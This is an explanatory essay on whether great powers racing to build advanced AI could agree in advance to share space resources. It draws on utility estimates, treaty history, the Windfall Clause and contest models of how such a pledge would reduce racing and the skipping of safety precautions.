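Most estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility are at least 1, high enough for the required share to keep falling as the total grows. *Non-identical quadruplets* (Groom and Maddison, 2015) combined four methods for the United Kingdom, based on the tax system, saving, consumer demand and reported wellbeing. Its best estimate was 1.5, with a confidence interval that excluded 1. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard et al., 2008) used happiness surveys from more than 50 countries and got estimates between 1.19 and 1.34.

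Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, looked specifically at attitudes to risk, where the equivalent number is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. They collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and found that publication bias inflates the published figures. After correcting for this, they put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

The table shows the results of applying these numbers literally to Forethought's race with 10²⁰ units at stake, even odds and a fallback of 1 unit. For comparison, the first row uses an arbitrary figure just below the logarithm.

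| Elasticity | Source | Smallest guaranteed amount worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 10¹⁷ units |
| 1 | Elminejad and colleagues, economics | 10¹⁰ units |
| 1.19 | *The Marginal Utility of Income*, lowest | 38 units |
| 1.34 | *The Marginal Utility of Income*, highest | 8 units |
| 1.5 | Groom and Maddison | 4 units |

Each side in the model owns 10 units today. On the British estimate, a government would give up an even chance of owning the reachable universe in return for less than half of what it already has, to avoid the risk of dropping to 1 unit. It is hard to believe that any great power is so timid. The results are also sensitive to the elasticity. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1, which is well within the range of published estimates, raises the required amount from 4 units to ten billion.

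The data cover only a tiny part of the scale. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) remarks that academics know little about the value of extra income outside a range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year. That range spans one tenfold increase, while going from 1 unit to 10²⁰ takes twenty. If someone had a desire for resources that grew in proportion to the amount, but was too weak to matter until the later increases, their behaviour at ordinary incomes would not reveal it.

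Another problem with using this literature is that people's choices reveal which outcomes they prefer, but not by how much. Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that economists therefore need strong assumptions to work out how much wellbeing an extra dollar brings from the gambles people accept. Two people could turn down the same bet, one because extra money would hardly improve their life and the other because they dislike risk.

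Part of this criticism doesn't apply to a sharing pledge, because the required share depends only on which gambles a party would take, not on why it would refuse others. But this means the happiness surveys and tax schedules are the wrong kind of evidence, since they are not about gambles. The estimates of risk aversion are closer to the right kind.

No survey seems to have asked people how they would divide the resources of space, or whether they would take a guaranteed share over a gamble for everything. The nearest equivalent is a YouGov poll of almost 16,000 Americans, reported in Straight Arrow's *The viral ‘$50k or coin-flip for $1M’ question is less about math*. Most preferred a guaranteed $50,000, or 5% of the prize, to an even chance of $1 million.

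This preference is more cautious than logarithmic utility predicts. A person with logarithmic utility would take the certain $50,000 only if they already had less than about $2,800. Someone who already had $50,000 would need an elasticity of about 1.9 to make the same choice. Straight Arrow quotes an economist who attributes the preference to financial pressure and the regret people expect to feel each time a bill arrives after they lose the coin flip. Governments have bills too, but a finance minister is unlikely to feel the same regret over failing to win the universe.

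Vice's *Scientists Surveyed People About Space. The Comments Are Out of This World* describes a separate poll in which 81% of participants agreed that outer space should belong to everyone and that no one country should be able to claim control of it. This suggests that a sharing pledge might be popular, but also that many people would object to two governments dividing the stars between themselves.

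### When different values help

Differences between parties have mostly been obstacles so far, but they can also make a deal easier, because each side can give up what it cares about less.

A deal can work even if only one side has diminishing returns. Suppose one of the two powers in Forethought's 10,000-unit race has linear utility and the other has logarithmic utility. At even odds, the linear side needs about 5,000 units to accept a deal and the logarithmic side needs 100, which leaves 4,900 to bargain over. That is half the surplus in the original example, but both sides can still gain a lot. For example, a split of 7,500 and 2,500 would give the linear side 50% more than it would expect from racing and the logarithmic side 25 times the least it would accept.

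The two sides can also make trades that depend on how large the total turns out to be. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the total is large and 10 if it is small, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to give him 8 if it is small. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's average falls to 44, but his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 units to 35.5 because he is less exposed to the bad outcome.

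Parties may also want different parts of the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people have fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and builds a utopia that most people would recognise, while the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, so each group gets nearly everything it wanted. If 10 billion galaxies are reachable, as estimated, the majority keeps only one ten-billionth of them, but that is still about a dozen stars for every person now alive.

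Parties could also trade on differences in patience and in attitudes to risk. A government that wants to benefit people alive today would value sunlight it can collect this century, while a party that cares only about the total amount it gets can wait billions of years. A party with linear values would also accept the risk that aliens already own some of its galaxies if it got enough extra ones in return, and a cautious party would sell it those uncertain claims.

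The patient party, which takes the distant galaxies, still has to launch its probes from the Solar System. The launch would take little energy, but whoever controls the Solar System could stop it, so the patient party has to trust its neighbour at the beginning. After that, the neighbour can do little to reach it.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could get much more wellbeing out of resources than humans can. Such minds might need fewer resources to stay alive, think thousands of times faster and feel more intense pleasure than any human brain allows. A total utilitarian who accepted this would want to give them all the resources, which would be a disaster for humans.

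Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and a compromise that gives 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. By total utilitarian standards, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because 0.01% of the total would still be far more than humanity has now.

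The first figure follows from linear values. The second depends on the utility curve, and logarithmic utility nearly supports it. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in energy adds one point. If humanity's current energy use is zero points and every reachable star counts as another Sun, the whole endowment is worth between 31 and 34 points, depending on the estimated number of stars. A human share of 0.01% is worth 4 points less, which is still 87 or 88% of the value of the whole. With a square-root curve, it would be worth 1%.

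Shulman and Bostrom think this future would be hard to keep stable. Digital minds could copy themselves very quickly and come to vastly outnumber humans. If everyone then had an equal vote and an equal claim to a basic income, the human share would not last long. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, but are uneasy about engineering preferences to secure consent.

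Two parties with linear values gain much less from trade if they want different things. They might still find what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, which serves both at once. If one side wants as much bliss as possible and the other wants as much wisdom as possible, they could fill their galaxies with beings who are both blissful and wise. But a use of resources that is ideal for one set of values will rarely be close to ideal for another. Even a perfect hybrid could only double what each of two equal parties gets.

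Similar values can make a deal harder to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two people who both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship. Nothing they build can satisfy both of them, but either could easily make a deal with someone who cares mostly about nature. Rival powers that each want to spread their own way of life across the universe would have the same problem as the two worshippers.

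### Paying for shared goals together

Parties with linear values have another way to gain from a deal if they share some goals. In a hypothetical society from Forethought's work on moral public goods, a million people each own a galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something they all value, such as civilisations of flourishing people. They value both in proportion to the amount, but each cares a thousand times more about simulations of themselves than about the shared good, and hardly at all about simulations of anyone else.

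Without an agreement, they all simulate themselves. If they agree to switch, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Poverty relief in distant countries is a present-day example, since many people want more of it even if they will never meet anyone who benefits.

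The gain depends on how many people join, which is a problem for a pledge between two great powers. If two equal powers each put their resources into a common project, each gets only twice as much of it as its own resources would produce. Each should do so only if it values a unit of the project more than half as much as a unit of its own plans. The much larger gains in the example would require governments to pass their shares on to millions of citizens, who would then have to coordinate.

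Coordination among millions is difficult because each person would prefer to keep simulating themselves while everyone else pays. A contract that required everyone to sign would fail if one person refused. If it required only 90% to sign, most people would hope to be in the other 10%. Forethought concludes that taxation, which is how governments pay for public goods now, is the most reliable solution. Two governments would have less trouble coordinating, because each would know that the project could not go ahead without its participation, but they would also have much less to gain.

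It is also uncertain whether people would respond to the better bargain. Forethought observes that donors rarely give more after learning that some charities do vastly more good per dollar than others. They seem to set aside a fixed fraction of their money for good causes, regardless of how much good it does. If that habit survived, a joint fund would help each contribution achieve more toward shared goals but wouldn't attract more contributions.

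National loyalty could also draw money away from shared goods. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist cares 100 times more about benefits to their own country than about a good that everyone shares. They would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people, because ten times as many contributors would not make up for caring a hundredth as much. Two rival countries full of such people could each fund national projects and no shared ones. A pledge could set aside part of the surplus for shared goals before the two sides divided the rest. Forethought's paper on early agreements mentions this as one possible use for the 9,800 spare units in its model.

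## What a pledge would have to specify

A treaty promising the loser of an AI race 40% of the stars would also have to specify which stars, who counts as a loser, when the promise falls due, and how a government can promise something that international law does not let it own. If these terms were drafted carelessly, the loser could end up with an enormous share that it can't use.

### Which resources to share

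A winner could give away nearly all the resources in space and still keep the ones that matter most to its rival. If the winner kept the Milky Way and handed over the other 10 billion or so reachable galaxies, the loser would own 99.99999999% of the total, but the winner would still own the Sun, the planets, the asteroids and the only place anyone's probes can leave from.

The Solar System is a tiny part of the endowment, but whoever controls it may also get the rest. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country that leads in AI might for a time produce 90% of the world's output because its technology is better, but that other countries will catch up once technology approaches its limits. If the leader takes 90% of the Solar System's resources while it is ahead, however, it keeps its lead permanently, because rivals that copy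 its machines still won't have its share of the sunlight. A country that took everything would hold more than 99.9% of all resources, and Davidson thinks it could plausibly go on to control the resources beyond the Solar System.

He leaves open how large a share of the new resources a leader could take. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of them, especially if other countries see the danger and collect their own. It might get more than 90% if being first brings a large advantage.

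Growth that feeds on itself could create such an advantage. Machines in space could use sunlight and material from asteroids to build more machines, until they formed a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If the number of collectors doubled every six months, a rival that started four years late would need to begin with 256 times as many as the leader did to catch up. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade everyone else's. But any country able to build such machines would know the danger of starting late, and a project this large would be hard to hide for long. A country whose economy grows fast enough on Earth could also dominate its rivals before it builds much in space.

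On any of these accounts, the contest for other galaxies comes last. If a pledge covered only distant galaxies, the winner could take everything near the Sun without breaking it. The winner could then decide whether to let the loser's probes leave, and nobody could challenge it.

A pledge that covered only the Solar System would protect the loser for as long as most people now alive are likely to care, but it would let the winner claim every other star by launching some probes. Drafters could set a separate percentage for each region. The two sides might split the Sun's output almost evenly, because neither would feel safe without a good part of it, and divide the galaxies less evenly. But the winner will be least willing to give up a share of the nearby resources, since a rival could use them to build weapons.

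### How to measure a share

The simplest way to define a share is to list places, but places differ in how much energy they supply. Most stars are red dwarfs, many of which give off less than a hundredth of the Sun's light, so half the stars could supply far less than half the energy. A list of places would not work at all for dividing the Sun's energy. Two powers could not each take one side of the Sun, because orbiting collectors travel all the way round it. They could not take an inner and an outer zone either, because the inner collectors would block light from reaching the outer ones.

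The two sides could instead agree to share a fraction of the energy that either collects. Somebody would have to meter it, and the winner could reduce what it owed by collecting less until the loser gave up. The winner could also easily cut off energy supplied from its own equipment, while taking back a star that the loser had already settled would be much harder.

Tradeable titles would let parties exchange their share for things they value more. Forethought considers two ways a government could issue them. It could auction rights to stars or sunlight, as the United States auctions rights to radio frequencies. The first American spectrum auction raised more than $600 million, though people had treated the idea as a joke when economists first proposed it. Alternatively, the government could give every citizen the same number of "star credits" to keep or sell. An auction would be a poor way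 to deliver a promised share, because the winner's citizens might have nearly all the money by the time it was held. If they held 99% of the world's wealth and everyone bid in proportion to their wealth, everyone else would get 1% of the stars.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue against both common ownership and equal shares for every person. Common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to good use, while equal shares would split them into billions of fragments, making it expensive to assemble enough for any large project. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if the first to arrive keeps what it takes, because trade will move resources to whoever values them most. They note that Rockefeller and Carnegie began with huge advantages in oil and steel, but neither man's company dominates the world market today.

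Standard Oil, however, operated under a government strong enough to break it up, and Goldstein and Salib cite that breakup as an example of what democracies can do. A state that owned the Solar System would have no such government above it. Trade also cannot help a loser that has nothing to sell. Goldstein and Salib's argument is a good reason to make promised shares tradeable and not too small, but a weak reason to do without a promise.

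A ban on selling the rights would protect people from selling too cheaply, but it would also prevent the exchanges that make a deal attractive to parties who want different things. People might still trade votes on how to use the resources. Forethought points out that most democracies ban selling votes, but swapping them is effectively legal in the United States and routine among legislators.

A guaranteed minimum would suit a party that wants enough to be safe and prosperous and cares little about the rest. But nobody knows how many resources there are in total. A promise of a million galaxies would give away 0.01% of the endowment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's count, and about 10% on the lowest estimate in the older literature, 10¹⁸ stars. If travel between galaxies turned out to be impossible, the winner could not keep the promise. A fraction adjusts to the total, and drafters could combine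 the two by promising a fraction with a fixed minimum taken from nearby resources.

The parties could also share decisions instead of resources. A reader commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* worried that rival powers spreading into space would bring war, threats and wasteful competition. The reader preferred a joint superintelligence that would manage all the resources and give the United States and China each some influence over it. This avoids drawing boundaries, but the parties would have to do all their bargaining over the design of one system. A party that was repeatedly overruled would also have no territory of its own to fall back on.

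### Who promises and who receives

Two great powers could negotiate more easily than two hundred states, but the excluded states would have good reason to call the result a carve-up. Spain and Portugal made such a deal in the Treaty of Tordesillas, signed in June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage. It drew a line down the Atlantic, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could claim lands west of the line and Portugal lands east of it, unless a Christian monarch already ruled them.

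The negotiators had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. Portugal acquired a claim to Brazil, which no European is known to have seen at the time. The treaty drew the line on only one side of the globe, so the two crowns later quarrelled over the spice islands in what is now Indonesia and needed a second treaty in 1529. Other European powers, including France, England and the Netherlands, never accepted the division and founded colonies where they could. The people who already lived in the Americas had no say in the treaty.

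The Treaty of Tordesillas largely kept Spain and Portugal from fighting each other over the new lands, and a sharing pledge would have roughly the same purpose. The stars have no known inhabitants to conquer, but people on Earth whose governments had not signed would have a grievance. If only the United States and China signed, nearly four in five people would share the danger of an AI race without receiving anything from the settlement.

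If the argument for sharing is sound, the two powers would lose very little by including everyone else. Suppose the evenly matched rivals in Forethought's 10,000-unit model set aside 2,000 units for others and take 4,000 each. On the logarithmic scale, each rival's share is worth 3.6 points, compared with 3.7 from an even two-way split and 2 from racing. A government that signed a two-party pledge because half the universe is nearly as good as all of it could hardly object to giving up a fifth of its share. For a government with linear values, giving up a fifth would be a real sacrifice, but that government would have had little reason to sign in the first place.

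MacAskill has drafted a formula for dividing an outsiders' portion, though of equity in an AI project rather than of space resources. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he describes a group of democracies jointly building AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. His draft reserves 10% of the project's equity for all countries "in good standing", with half split equally between them and half in proportion to population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, India would get about 0.9% of the equity and Tuvalu about 0.03%, but Tuvalu would get some 4,000 times as much per person. The equal half is presumably meant to win small countries' support.

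To stay in good standing, a country must stop training the most advanced AI models itself. A sharing pledge could use the same condition, so that a rival would earn its share by not racing. But this would also give the winner an excuse to withhold the share, because it could accuse the loser of secretly training a forbidden model.

Governments that signed a pledge would have to bind the companies under their control, because a company that had promised nothing might win the race. Davidson thinks it unlikely but plausible that one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company's own promise could also fail, because its government could take over the company or forbid it to share the resources.

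If the pledge named people rather than states as recipients, a country's citizens could still collect their share after it lost its independence, wherever they lived and whoever governed them. The drawback is that the officials who decide whether to race might lose their positions along with their country, and they would gain little more from the payment than any other citizen.

Drafters would also have to decide who gets a share. MacAskill asks, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), whether an equal division should include future generations or digital people, and what to do about people who don't want to own a distant star. Limiting shares to people alive on a fixed date would exclude everyone born later, but giving a share to every new person would shrink existing shares as the population grew.

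Digital minds could copy themselves so quickly that the second rule would be unworkable. To keep AIs from outnumbering human voters, Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AIs' total vote or how fast they reproduce, and perhaps excluding AIs that merely do what a particular human wants. A pledge could similarly reserve a fixed share of resources for digital minds to divide among themselves, however many there were.

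### What triggers the promise

A pledge must identify the moment when one side has won. If the trigger comes too late, the winner may already be strong enough to ignore it. If it depends on something only the winner can observe, such as the abilities of a secret AI system, the winner can deny that it has happened. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when somebody has built AGI. A committee could do that inside a shared project whose members see the same tests, but two rivals would each have to let it into their most secret laboratories.

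Events that outsiders can see would be safer triggers. MacAskill suggests that restrictions on taking space resources could begin when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's, or when an intelligence explosion starts. The first is easier to check, although the parties would still have to agree on what to count. One per cent of world output is now more than $1 trillion a year, and satellite television and navigation already earn hundreds of billions but give no one control of the Solar System's resources. A trigger based on energy collected away from Earth would better reflect that control.

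Drafters could also apply the pledge from the start instead of waiting for a single trigger. Even the first asteroid mine would owe a share, however small. Both sides would learn whether the measurement and payment worked while neither was yet strong enough to ignore the other.

### The danger of deciding too early

An early deal is attractive because nobody knows who will win, but the value of the resources is also unknown at that stage. Forethought calls this the main worry about all such agreements. The concern is that a party will later realise it should never have accepted the terms, even given what it could have known at the time. Most societies stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts for this reason. Ordinary regret at losing is not enough to justify forbidding a bet, since every bet has a loser who regrets it.

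Russia's experience in the 1990s shows how badly an equal division can turn out. The government gave every citizen vouchers representing a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about owning shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A poor government that owned 0.03% of the stars might make the same mistake if a great power offered to cancel its debts.

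One safeguard is a time limit. Forethought suggests a first agreement between great powers could cover only the resources they are likely to use within about 20 years, and commit them to negotiating again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources were worth. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent terms started five years later, and those terms took effect four years after that. He adds that drafters could measure the time limit in computation instead of years, since AI might cause a great deal of change in a short period.

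Twenty years is long enough for probes to reach a few nearby stars but no other galaxy, so an agreement of that length would mostly cover the Solar System. But if one side is much stronger when the agreement ends, it can dictate the next one. Forethought also warns that both sides might race to be in the stronger position by then, and that the original deal might break down. A pledge that expires soon after somebody wins would end just when it was needed. Drafters could avoid this by letting the pledge expire only if nobody has won. If somebody did win, it would become permanent, but this would fix the terms just as people began to understand them.

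Forethought's other safeguards are mainly for deals between private people. One is a cap that would stop anyone from signing away more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A 10% cap on a deal between two powers would preserve most of the benefit if their utility is logarithmic. Suppose the two sides have even odds of winning the 10,000-unit race, and the winner owes the loser 10%. Each side ends up with either 9,000 units or about 1,000, which is worth 3.48 points on average. This deal provides 87% of the improvement over racing that an even split would, or 63% with a square-root curve.

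The cap leaves the other 90% with the winner, rather than keeping it available for wiser people to allocate later. A more cautious pledge could guarantee each side 10% and forbid anyone to claim the remaining 80% until a later process had decided what to do with it. On the logarithmic scale, each side's 1,000 units would be worth 3 points, which is better than racing even if neither side ever got more. Powers with square-root utility would need about 2,550 units each to prefer the pledge to racing, so they would refuse unless they expected a good part of the rest.

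A pledge could also include grounds for cancelling it. Courts already release people from contracts that they signed under duress or by mistake, or whose terms are grossly unfair, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought would also let a court, or an AI model that both parties had agreed on in advance, void a deal that was clearly unwise when they made it. It would be hard to tell a real mistake from a bet that went badly. Between states, the winner of the race would have the strongest motive to find a mistake, and broad grounds for cancellation would give it a respectable way out of its pledge.

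Forethought also considers requiring people to pass a test of understanding before they make a deal. Nobody can set such a test for a government, but a country could require a referendum or a large majority in its legislature before it signed. Either requirement would slow the negotiations while the race continued.

### What a state may legally promise

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an obstacle to any pledge that divides territory. Article II bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. More than 110 states are parties to the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia. If the United States promised China 40% of the stars, it would be promising territory that neither country is allowed to own.

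A pledge to share what each side extracts is easier to defend legally than a pledge to divide up places. A 2015 US law lets citizens own and sell resources they obtain from asteroids, but disclaims US sovereignty over the asteroids themselves. Countries that sign the Artemis Accords, a set of US-led principles for space exploration, likewise accept that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. On this view, two states could lawfully promise each other part of the energy they collect. It is less clear that the argument holds for a state that surrounds an entire star with its equipment, because that looks a lot like occupation.

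Private ownership is another possible route. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023) says current multilateral agreements do not settle whether private operators may claim territory on celestial bodies or own what they extract. It warns that competition for resources could, in the worst case, lead to military conflict, and that amending the treaty may take too long to prevent it. A state would still have to recognise and defend any private title. Under Article VI, states are also responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government could not simply have a company claim the stars on its behalf.

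Two powers could also avoid the word "ownership" and promise only not to send probes to certain regions or interfere with each other's activities there. The Antarctic Treaty similarly sets aside the question of who owns Antarctica and sets rules for how its parties behave there. If the two non-interference zones together covered the whole sky, other governments would probably recognize them as a division of ownership. But any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, so the law is more likely to affect how the pledge looks than to stop two determined great powers from making it.

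The Moon Agreement of 1979 is the closest treaty to a sharing pledge. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and bars states, companies and individuals from owning those resources while they are still in place. The treaty's parties also commit to setting up an international system to manage extraction when it is about to become feasible. One purpose of that system is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon.

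The agreement covers the Solar System apart from Earth, but not other stars. It specifies no percentages. Fewer than 20 states have joined, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them. Their absence is discouraging, because joining would have committed them to sharing resources that nobody could yet reach, so they would have given up nothing at the time. A two-party pledge would also conflict with the agreement's central idea that the resources belong to everyone, so no two states may divide them between themselves.

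### The Windfall Clause and other promises

The most developed contract of this kind deals with money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could make only through an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning so much.

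The amount a company owes depends on its profits as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rate rises with each successive slice of profit, as it does with income tax. In the proposal's example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

| Slice of profits, as a fraction of gross world product | Rate owed | Owed on $5 trillion |
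|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, as profits stop at 1.9% |

The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of the profits. For a company that thinks it has a 1% chance of ever earning that much, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing today would cost about $650 million, even if it then had to pay $488 billion every year forever. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Discounting future payments at exactly 10% a year, the rate they state, gives a cost closer to $1 billion, but either sum is small for a company hoping to make trillions.

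The low expected cost also helps make the promise lawful. American courts judge a company's decisions by what its managers could expect at the time, and generally allow gifts that may benefit the company. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, soon after investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion before tax from the options, but they were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them.

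Several features of the Windfall Clause would carry over to space. The obligation grows with the company's profits as a share of the world economy, so inflation or general growth alone cannot trigger it. Small payments begin before profits become enormous, which shows that the company means to pay and tests the payment system. No rate reaches 100%, so a company always gains by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues also want companies that sign to remain competitive with those that don't, since otherwise the clause would help the least generous company win.

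Profits, however, are a poor measure of wealth in space. A company that owned a galaxy and used it for its own purposes might sell nothing and report no profit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that even on Earth, companies will avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting, or simply refuse. The money would also go to humanity in general, with no special share for rivals, so a company that lost the race would be in much the same position as without the clause, except that its owners would share in the general benefit. Economists have modelled whether a clause like this would still make companies race less.

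As of late 2026, no government or AI company appears to have promised anyone a share of space resources, although a line in a speech or a company's founding documents would be easy to miss. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that profits beyond the cap would go to its non-profit parent, but that was a promise about money, and OpenAI has since dropped the cap.

MacAskill's proposal is more modest than a pledge. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests that any new space law or treaty could include a clause making claims to resources beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement. He thinks the clause could be added without much resistance because the officials concerned do not expect anyone to reach another star for a very long time. The same expectation keeps governments from discussing the larger question of how to share space resources. He expects them to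 take it seriously only once an intelligence explosion is well under way, with perhaps a few years left before large-scale settlement begins.

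## Whether a promised share would reduce racing

A sharing pledge would make an AI race safer only if it reduced what each side gains by hurrying. Otherwise, governments could sign it as insurance against losing and still race as hard as before.

### How a prize drives effort

Economists model races as contests, in which rivals put in effort to improve their chances of winning a prize. In the simplest kind, each of two rivals chooses how much effort to make, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A side that makes three-quarters of the effort has a 75% chance. Neither side gets its effort back, whether it wins or loses.

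Suppose one side makes effort x, the other makes effort y, and G is the win-lose gap. The first side's chance of winning is x/(x + y). One more small unit of effort raises that chance by y/(x + y)², so it brings a benefit of G × y/(x + y)² and costs one unit. The side keeps adding effort until the benefit of another unit no longer exceeds its cost. Evenly matched rivals make the same effort, and when y equals x, the benefit of another unit is G/(4x). Setting this equal to 1 gives the result:

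effort = win-lose gap ÷ 4

Halving the gap therefore halves the effort on both sides. Effort stays proportional to the gap if there are more rivals, or if effort has a stronger or weaker effect on the chance of winning, though the ratio of effort to gap changes.

Forethought does not calculate racing effort, but its 10,000-unit model gives the values of winning and losing. With logarithmic utility and no pledge, winning is worth 4 points and losing is worth 0. If the winner gives up 1%, it keeps 9,900 units, worth 3.996 points, while the loser has 101 units including its fallback, worth 2.004. The pledge therefore reduces the gap between winning and losing from 4 points to 1.99. The table shows the same calculation for other shares and utility curves.

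| Share pledged to the loser | Cut in effort, logarithm | Cut in effort, square root | Cut in effort, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 76% | 36% | 20% |
| 25% | 88% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If utility is linear, pledging a share narrows the gap between winning and losing by twice that share, because the winner gives up what the loser gains. An even split removes the reason to race under any utility function. But a small pledge has a large effect only if returns diminish quickly, and the size of the universe matters only in that case. With 10²⁰ units at stake, pledging 1% would cut the effort of rivals with logarithmic utility by 90%. It would cut the effort of rivals with linear utility by 2%, regardless of the total at stake.

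In the contest, parties with linear values also have a reason to sign. They gain nothing from insurance, but a pledge reduces the effort they put into racing. In the 10,000-unit race, each side would win 5,000 units on average and spend effort worth 2,500 units. A 10% pledge leaves average winnings unchanged and reduces each side's effort by 500 units.

### Races in which hurrying is dangerous

In this contest, effort burdens only the side that makes it, whereas a careless AI project could harm everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that danger. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't,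 there is a disaster.

Every team values winning at 1 and a disaster at 0. A team values a rival's success at 1 minus its own enmity, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore equals the difference in value between winning and losing to a rival, and a promise to share would reduce it if the teams believed the promise.

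Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that takes slightly less care gains a better chance of winning, which matters more to it the greater its enmity. It also faces a higher risk of disaster if it wins. When these effects balance, the result is:

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Safety cannot go above 1, so everybody takes full precautions once enmity is low enough. A high maximum capability also makes the race safer, because the outcome then depends on skill and skipping precautions gains little.

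Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They do not model a pledge, but their formulas apply to the 10,000-unit race. The table assumes that there are two teams, that the maximum capability is 1, and that a disaster and the fallback are each worth 0 to both teams.

| Pledge | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
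|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1%, logarithmic utility | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 10%, logarithmic utility | 0% | 46% | 22% |
| 1%, linear utility | 49% | 66% | 66% |
| 10%, linear utility | 44% | 65% | 63% |

The zero-risk results depend on the number of teams. With five ignorant teams instead of two, the risk is 80% without a pledge and still 60% if the winner gives 1% to each loser.

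When each team knows only its own capability, the risk also falls slowly as enmity declines, and would still be about a third with hardly any enmity left. The teams' scores bunch together as enmity falls, so a team that took slightly more care would let many weaker rivals overtake it. A pledge would help in that situation, but the teams would also need a common safety standard.

Another model shows more clearly when sharing matters. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a race with many rounds. In each round, a team either takes precautions or skips them to move faster, and teams tend to copy whoever does best. The risk of a setback grows with the number of rounds in which the winner skipped precautions. A careless team that suffers a setback loses everything it has earned, but the setback doesn't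 harm the others.

Suppose careless teams move 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is far larger than any profit along the way. If a team that never takes precautions has less than a 33% chance of a setback, skipping them is best for both the group and each team. Above 78%, taking precautions is best for both. Between 33% and 78%, the group would do better if teams were careful, but they end up careless because a careless team always reaches the prize before a careful one.

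In Han and colleagues' model, the winner takes the whole prize. If the winner instead gives the loser a quarter of it, the range of conflict narrows to between 33% and 67%, under the same condition for carelessness to spread. With an even split, the conflict disappears. These figures assume linear payoffs, and the range would shrink faster with diminishing returns.

### The Windfall Clause model

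*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the Windfall Clause's donations to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. It focuses on the case where everyone knows everyone's capability.

The model uses a number, d, for how much companies dislike the donation. At d = 0, a company is as happy with the donation as it would be keeping the money, and at d = 1, it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. A clause committing the winner to donate a fraction t of its windfall multiplies enmity by (1 − t)/(1 − td). For example, donating half the windfall when d is 0.4 reduces enmity by 37.5%. Any donation lowers the risk, provided the companies consider it better than a disaster.

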